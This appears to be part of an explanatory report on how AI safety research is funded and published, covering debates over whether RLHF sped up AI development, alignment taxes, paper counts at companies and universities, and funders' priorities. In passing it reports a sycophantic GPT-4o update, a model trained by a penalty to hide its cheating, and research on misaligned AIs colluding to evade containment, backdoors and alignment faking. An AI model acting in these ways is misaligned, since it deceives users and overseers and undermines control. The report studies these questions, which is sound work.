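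Christiano noted elsewhere that Anthropic had trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic used it for research without attracting public attention, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. RLHF alone therefore did not start a race, and a laboratory could get the research benefit without the publicity. Christiano thought critics should object to companies generating hype rather than to safety research that makes products more viable.

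Overall, the evidence favors Christiano's explanation of ChatGPT's sudden popularity, though Habryka can still reasonably argue that RLHF made it fit for public release. The evidence is not enough to quantify RLHF's share of the effect. The estimates also predate reasoning models such as o1 and R1, which developers trained with reinforcement learning. If experience with RLHF helped laboratories develop these models sooner, the total acceleration was larger than either man calculated.

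Christiano considered the training of GPT-3 a much more plausible source of acceleration than RLHF. He thought the field's most persistent mistake had been to prefer clever ideas to spending money on larger models, and that people concerned about safety had helped correct it when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they had done this deliberately to advance capabilities, so any acceleration that resulted was not a side effect of safety research.

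### Whether small advances compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published in 2023 by researchers at the safety company Conjecture, disputed Christiano's reasoning. The researchers argued that it is risky to assume others will soon make the same discovery. For example, they said a small group of players of the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting for a few years before laboratories adopted it. They also rejected the argument about delay, arguing that finding out what existing models can do itself advances capabilities, and warned that a small advance today compounds into a large one later.

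Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, replied that compounding does not have this effect if progress is exponential. Suppose capability grows at a constant rate *k*, and a discovery multiplies it once by 1 + ε. Any later level of capability then arrives sooner by

**Δt = ln(1 + ε) / k**

If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, no matter how early the discovery was made. The time saved stays the same even though the discovery adds more capability in absolute terms each year.

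Conjecture replied with an example in which a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment now. Growing at 20% a year, that investment adds about $12 billion after ten years, much more than the same discovery would add if it came at the end. This is true only because $2 billion is a larger fraction of the smaller total now, so ε is larger. The formula fails if a discovery also raises *k*, for instance by drawing more companies into the field. Habryka feared that ChatGPT had done this, which would make the acceleration hard to bound.

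### Advice to avoid side effects on capability

Some researchers would rather choose safety research that doesn't speed up AI development. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that are a side effect of safety work. They regard the effect of greater intelligence on safety as mixed, because it can make a model more careful or more dangerous. They advise researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capability, and to show that the method improves the balance between them. They add that the most cautious researchers should aim for no effect on general capability.

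Hendrycks and Mazeika list RLHF as one of their examples of what to avoid, because raters prefer smarter models, so training on raters' preferences can amount to making a model smarter. They want researchers to teach models lasting human values instead, such as the worth of knowledge or friendship. They also advise safety researchers who want truthful models to work on calibration and honesty, and to leave accuracy to others.

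Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to reduce how much capability safety features sacrifice, so that future developers will include those features. Their ideal is an alignment tax of zero. They see a negative tax, which AE Studio hoped would win over reluctant developers, as a reason for caution.

Christiano objected to this in a discussion of Altman's interview. With one unit of anything defined as what takes a similar amount of labor to achieve, he preferred 10 units of safety and 1 of capability to 1 unit of safety and none of capability. He proposed judging research by

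**value = safety progress − X × acceleration**

where X is how much harm a unit of acceleration does. On this rule the first project is better as long as X is below 9. A rule that forbids side effects would always choose the second. Christiano guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up AI by less than 1%, compared with perhaps 3% for the same number of extra people working on capabilities.

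A defender of the stricter rule replied that people judge such trade-offs badly when money and competition push them towards capability. The defender argued that a simple aim of avoiding side effects is harder to bend, even if a perfect calculation would sometimes allow them. The argument is serious because X is unknown and a laboratory can easily persuade itself that X is small. Christiano was sympathetic to a narrower version, that safety researchers should not build larger models just to study their dangers sooner.

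However, the strict rule would exclude a lot of safety research. Unreliable and dishonest answers keep companies from using AI in many products, so nearly any practical improvement in reliability or honesty makes AI more valuable. The rule's defender answered that commercial value differs from general capability, which researchers can measure with standard tests. But a rule based on that distinction would still allow the kind of acceleration that worried Habryka. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, so a researcher relying on such tests might have recorded almost no side effect from a method that helped sell AI to the public.

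Altman took the opposite position from Hendrycks and Mazeika, calling work on capabilities and work on alignment "almost the same thing". Christiano agreed that many safety methods make AI more useful, but he did not think this justified moving faster. He cares about how safe a system is at a given level of capability. A smarter model may understand better that people do not want to be harmed, but a less capable model could not harm them as much, so reaching the smarter one sooner does not make people safer.

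*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a more recent essay, supports a large effort to restrain capabilities but disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to abandon technical work in favor of that effort. It argues that learning how to make AI safe remains well worth the effort even if alignment is difficult.

### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, once seemed to do little to improve AI capabilities. In early 2023 the defender of the strict rule could not name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes a possible exception, H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language model design from December 2022.

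Most language models use attention, which compares every token in a text with the others, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. H3 mostly replaces attention with a state space model, which carries a running summary forward through the text, so doubling the length takes only slightly more than twice the computation. Earlier state space models had been worse at language, partly because they had trouble recalling and comparing earlier tokens, according to H3's designers. The designers credited Anthropic's research on "induction heads" as an inspiration. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.

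The case shows that interpretability can give designers of new architectures a useful idea, but not how much time it saved them. They might have found the same weakness through ordinary testing, and a promising design still needs more work before it produces a better leading model.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* observed that the capability papers using interpretability all seemed to rely on Anthropic's work on how transformers, the standard architecture, work in general. Research aimed more narrowly at models' values had instead led to a new way of steering their behavior. The commenter suggested that broad exploration is more likely to help capabilities because it uncovers whatever is easiest to exploit. This remains a hypothesis, since it compares only two research programs. If it is right, researchers could limit side effects by choosing what to study inside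 a model, without abandoning interpretability.

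## Which safety research gets funded and published

The commercial success of RLHF may have influenced which safety research people did next. The suspicion is that AI companies fund safety work that improves their products, give it more staff and computing power, publish its successes, and leave safety work with no commercial return to universities, charities and governments, which often can't afford to work on the largest models.

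Each step in this chain needs its own evidence. If every step holds, methods with a negative alignment tax will look more typical of safety research than they are, because methods that made products worse would have attracted less funding and fewer papers.

| Step | What would support it | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for useful safety work | Company papers cluster on useful topics more than other people's papers do | Companies work just as much on topics that reduce performance |
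| Useful work gets staff and computing power | Internal budgets favor it over equally promising work | Budgets follow risk or scientific promise |
| Companies publish its successes | Companies finish many projects with poor results and report few | Companies report poor results readily, or keep useful findings secret |
| Others have to do the rest | Neglected topics depend on outside money | Companies take them up without a commercial reason |

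Public evidence covers the first step fairly well and the second hardly at all.

### What the leading companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by searching the companies' websites and by searching a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 topics, mostly from its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. They also judged how much each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

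| Topic | Papers | Share | Expected benefit to products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | Large for RLHF, distant for methods such as debate |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect but possibly significant |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Allows higher-stakes uses, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Some lessons about making models more capable |
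| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Could limit capability and economic value |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Large |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current AI methods) | 2 | 3% | Unlikely in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Little, beyond allowing wider use |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Valuable as AI agents spread |
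| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

As the first step predicts, most of the papers are on topics that Delaney and colleagues expected to benefit products in some way. The four largest topics, all in this group, account for 69 of the 80 papers, while the five topics with little or no expected benefit account for eight.

Honest AI and agents that work together safely don't fit this pattern. Both would be very valuable to a company, yet they have three papers between them. This is partly because some work on honesty was still very theoretical. The search also missed relevant DeepMind papers on interacting agents because their titles lacked the right keywords or their first authors worked elsewhere. The same people counted the papers and judged how useful each topic was, so knowing the counts could have influenced their judgments.

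The largest topic is hard to interpret because it includes both RLHF, which had quickly improved products, and debate, which had not. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods with quick returns, but their study did not count the two kinds of paper separately. Interpretability, the second-largest topic, benefits products indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain this better than general commercial incentives.

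Companies also have reasons to avoid a topic that are unrelated to its usefulness. Deliberately building a deceptive model to test whether safety training can fix it could cause bad publicity and give governments evidence for new rules. It could also increase a company's legal liability, since a court may be more likely to find negligence if the company knew about a danger. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting this topic, along with interacting systems and safety by design.

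### Companies compared with universities

A focus on useful topics in company papers means little if everyone else's papers share it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and used a language model to sort these into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to each institution's share of the authors.

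The companies devoted 16% of their published research to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities. But company work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while companies' attention to bias declined. The "alignment" category does not separate work that served safety from work that served sales, because its definition includes making AI "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper that only made a chatbot more helpful could count.

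Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for eight kinds of risk in real use. The percentages in the table below are shares of each group's total output, 3,578 papers for universities and 1,527 for companies after splitting credit for joint papers.

| Risk or setting | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
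| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and sycophancy | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, relative to their output. It was the only area where companies had a clear lead, and it is also the area where reducing the risk most obviously improves the product. This is some of the best evidence for the first step, though it depends on keyword matches in a few dozen papers.

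The totals give the hypothesis less support. These eight areas made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, so universities neglected them nearly as much, even though they don't sell chatbots. This may be partly because universities lack data. Companies have records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong, while outside researchers have to work from press reports and a few released chat logs. A university team that wanted to study persuasion in a deployed chatbot might have no way to do it.

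Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choice of topics on both commercial incentives and an intellectual tradition focused on human extinction. Their counts do not test either explanation and would look the same whichever was responsible, because both would lead a company to study the model itself instead of its effects on users. Their data also omits the final version of the InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, so their citation figures understate the influence of the best-known case of useful safety research.

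Silva (November 2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analyzed 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers (roughly 35 a year) to 6.4% (roughly 1,300 a year) and overtook ethics.

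Silva found that 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, which classify research on harms to people and groups as ethics and research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk as safety. The reliance on automated metrics is more informative because it suggests that researchers favor questions they can answer easily by running a program. That preference would help explain the skew even in a field with no commercial sponsors.

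Silva offers another explanation, based on developers' safety policies rather than product benefits. Most leading developers' safety policies set limits for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control, but not for discrimination. Silva argues that these policies determine which evaluations people build, and that the evaluations influence which research others will fund and publish. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does little to sell the model, so companies must have other reasons for funding some safety work.

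### Staff and computing power

Budgets would be better evidence than papers, but companies publish little about how they divide resources among kinds of safety work. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to purposes other than serving paying customers. That figure doesn't separate safety research from capability research, or useful safety research from the rest. Gan's own model starts from an assumed safety share of 5%.

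Even full accounts might not settle the matter, because outsiders can measure computing power more easily than they can tell whether a project is safety or capability research, as Gan points out, and real safety research can advance both. A company that had promised to spend 20% on safety could meet that target by counting more of its preference training as safety work. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works usually has little downside, but this can change when the safety work also advances capability.

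### What independent funders ask for

Philanthropic and government funders have no product to improve, so their priorities help to show how much of the companies' pattern comes from commerce.

The most detailed list comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It was mainly concerned that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and that current safety methods might fail on systems far more capable than people.

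The call listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favorites. Companies had barely published on several of the favorites, including control evaluations, which test whether misaligned AIs could work together to get around the systems meant to contain them. Two more of these were hiding backdoors in models to check whether standard safety training finds or removes them, and experiments on AIs that only pretend to be aligned. Delaney and colleagues had found one company paper on deliberately misaligned models and none on control. This supports the fourth step, in which outside funders pay for research that companies leave undone.

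But Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for three areas: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. These resemble the long-term work that companies neglect. The call explicitly did not require transparent designs to compete with mainstream models, so usefulness was not the obstacle for them. When a company and a charity both hesitate over the same kind of research, the reason is more likely to be its difficulty and uncertain results than its lack of commercial value.

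Funders have their own preferences. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew and was not meant to rank research by importance. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page from a training program for safety researchers, describes how people working with the funder write up possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Looking for neglected topics corrects some of the skew in company research, but the preference for tractable ones can repeat it because useful methods often give quick, measurable results.

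Other funders explain their programs in terms of risk too. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), announced the first grants from the institute's global Alignment Project. New partners had brought the project's total funding to £27 million. The institute says it is needed because methods that work for today's models may not hold up as systems become more capable and autonomous. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers up to $5 million or more per project for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI.

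One funding call did favor work that makes AI more capable. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning asked for projects that would use AI to improve human decisions. But in February 2026 the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

These calls show what funders wanted to support, but not which applications they rejected or whether promising better performance ever helped or hurt an application.

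### What alignment researchers prefer

Researchers' own tastes could produce the same pattern without any pressure from employers. In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers then living on grants and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 18% of the respondents led or helped lead an alignment organization, and most were under 30.

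The respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities. They also generally disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities were mutually exclusive. More than 60% nevertheless supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development. AE Studio suggested that respondents thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would add little, but the survey did not ask for their reasons.

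They also wrongly predicted that other researchers would see the two goals as incompatible. Researchers who believe their colleagues disapprove of safety work that improves capabilities may avoid it or keep quiet about it, even though few colleagues object.

Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability when asked which research directions were promising. They rated practical methods such as fine-tuning lower, plans to have AI solve alignment lower still, and theoretical work lowest. The companies' publication record is similar in some ways, with interpretability and evaluations high and theory low. The similarity is evidence that researchers' tastes matter, since most respondents presumably did not have to improve anyone's product. AE Studio suspected that evaluations and interpretability appealed to researchers because they offered direct, measurable and prestigious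 progress in the short term.

The causation could also go the other way, if researchers who want jobs at the leading companies learn to like what those companies do. In written answers, some respondents described their field as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers.

The survey's self-selected sample is a weakness. One reader objected that a 15-minute survey with a small charitable reward would mostly attract people who were less involved or valued their time less. AE Studio answered that the range of organizations and the number of funded researchers showed the sample was good, but a varied sample can still be unrepresentative when people choose whether to take part. AE Studio also hoped to promote neglected approaches, and acknowledged that it had strong views of its own when it interpreted the written answers.

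### The pitch to investors and policymakers

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* is the clearest attempt to raise money by promising that alignment work improves capabilities. It followed a summit in Paris in early 2025 where the American vice president, JD Vance, tried to turn the conversation from AI safety to AI opportunity. AE Studio had been meeting policymakers in Washington and found them wary of anything that sounded like it would slow innovation. It responded that alignment, on balance, does not impede AI development.

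The essay compares alignment to the F-16, an American fighter plane whose designers insisted on low weight and agility when military leaders wanted heavier aircraft. Air forces around the world bought it because it performed better, not because they shared the designers' theory. AE Studio argues that companies will likewise choose aligned AI once it makes better and more reliable decisions.

The company asked policymakers to give computing credits, grants or preference in government contracts to companies that adopt good alignment methods, without penalizing those that do not. It also asked for a rapid expansion of AI systems that do alignment research themselves, and for a requirement that computing centers on federal land reserve some capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D". That requirement would write the filter into policy, because research that makes models safer but less capable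 would not qualify.

AE Studio cites ten recent papers to support its case, but not all of them do. In one, by Lin and colleagues, parameter averaging reduced an alignment tax but did not make it negative. Four others, as AE Studio describes them, mainly improved scores on mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. In one of these four, a model generates, combines and refines several answers to a planning problem. Calling that an alignment method because the model improves its own answers comes close to safetywashing.

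AE Studio complains that most money goes to a small cluster of less risky directions, and it wants governments to back unconventional ideas even though most will fail. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make its argument wrong. It sells alignment research, so it benefits when buyers believe that alignment pays for itself, and it advertises that three American defense and intelligence marketplaces have approved it as eligible for contracts.

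AE Studio says that lawmakers and their staff were actively looking for solutions of this kind, but the essay names no program that received money because of the argument.

### Which results come out

A favorable result is easier to announce. OpenAI could present process supervision as both better at mathematics and better for alignment, while a method that makes a model safer and slightly worse at mathematics gives a company less to advertise. Selective announcement can make a worthless method look good. Suppose a safety method has no effect on a benchmark, chance moves each laboratory's result up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, and only the laboratories that see a gain publish. If the chance variation follows a normal distribution, the average published gain will be

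**2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6 points**

That is larger than some of the gains reported as negative taxes. Independent replications would expose the error, but they seem to be uncommon. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations. One person classified all the papers, and with only ten in the sample, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. Navaie also argues that AI researchers in general have little incentive to report negative results.

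Delaney and colleagues note, however, that publishing safety research that also makes models more capable may help competitors. They expected companies to pursue honest AI because it is so useful, but possibly not to publish the results for the same reason. A useful method can therefore attract more money but lead to fewer papers. If this happens often, counts of papers understate how far companies' research favors useful methods.

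Researchers may also keep work private for safety reasons. Publishing a defense against jailbreaks may help attackers defeat it, so Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private. Researchers who worry about speeding up AI have a similar reason to withhold safety methods that would make models more capable. Unlike selective announcement, which exaggerates negative taxes, this secrecy hides them. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure so that reviewers can check a claim while dangerous or commercially sensitive details stay private.

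Companies may be publishing less research overall. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a broad decline between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons, but several universities also published less, so commercial secrecy cannot be the only cause.

Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI described its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and Google described a penalty that taught a model to hide its cheating. These examples count against a strict version of the third step, in which companies publish only successes, but they do not show how many other failures companies kept private.

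They also weaken the fourth step. Since 2025, the leading laboratories have extensively studied how to monitor a model's reasoning, despite what it costs them. Direct improvement to their products does not convincingly explain most of this work. They may want to protect their reputations or prepare for regulation, or they may be worried about the danger.

### Whether usefulness is the cause

Company safety papers cluster on topics that help products, but a third factor, such as how easy the projects are, could explain both the usefulness and the papers. In an invented example, a funder considers 100 safety projects. Half are useful to products, and most of those are easy. The funder cares only about whether a project is easy enough to succeed, and it funds 60% of the easy projects and 20% of the hard ones.

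| | Easy projects funded | Hard projects funded | Total funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to products | 24 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Not useful to products | 6 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Useful projects get money almost twice as often, even though the funder does not consider usefulness. The real pattern could arise in the same way. Researchers can test methods that improve today's models on those models, with plenty of data and a clear score. Regardless of the funder, they have no such models, data or score for testing a plan to align superintelligence.

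Delaney and colleagues, Strauss and colleagues, and Silva all count papers, and none of them isolates the cause of the skew, which could be usefulness, tractability, access to data or researchers' tastes. The case for a commercial cause is strongest where companies and universities differ, as they do on accuracy. It is weakest for interpretability, which grant-funded researchers also favor, and for long-term theory, which a major charity also treats cautiously.

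The history of RLHF supports a limited version of the hypothesis. Paul Christiano took up the method when most of the field considered it impractical, so commercial promise does not explain his choice. It explains much better why every leading laboratory later adopted RLHF and kept improving it. Usefulness may affect which safety ideas people expand more than which ones they first try.

A company can invest in RLHF because it sees better answers, without anyone describing the method as a negative alignment tax, so such investment doesn't show that the promise of usefulness attracts funding. To test this, a funder could send the same proposals to different reviewers, adding a paragraph about benefits to products to a random half of the copies. If those copies received higher scores, the added paragraph would be responsible, since the proposals would otherwise be identical. Companies could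 test the earlier steps by publishing a list of the safety projects they started, with the staff and computing power each received and whether its results were published.
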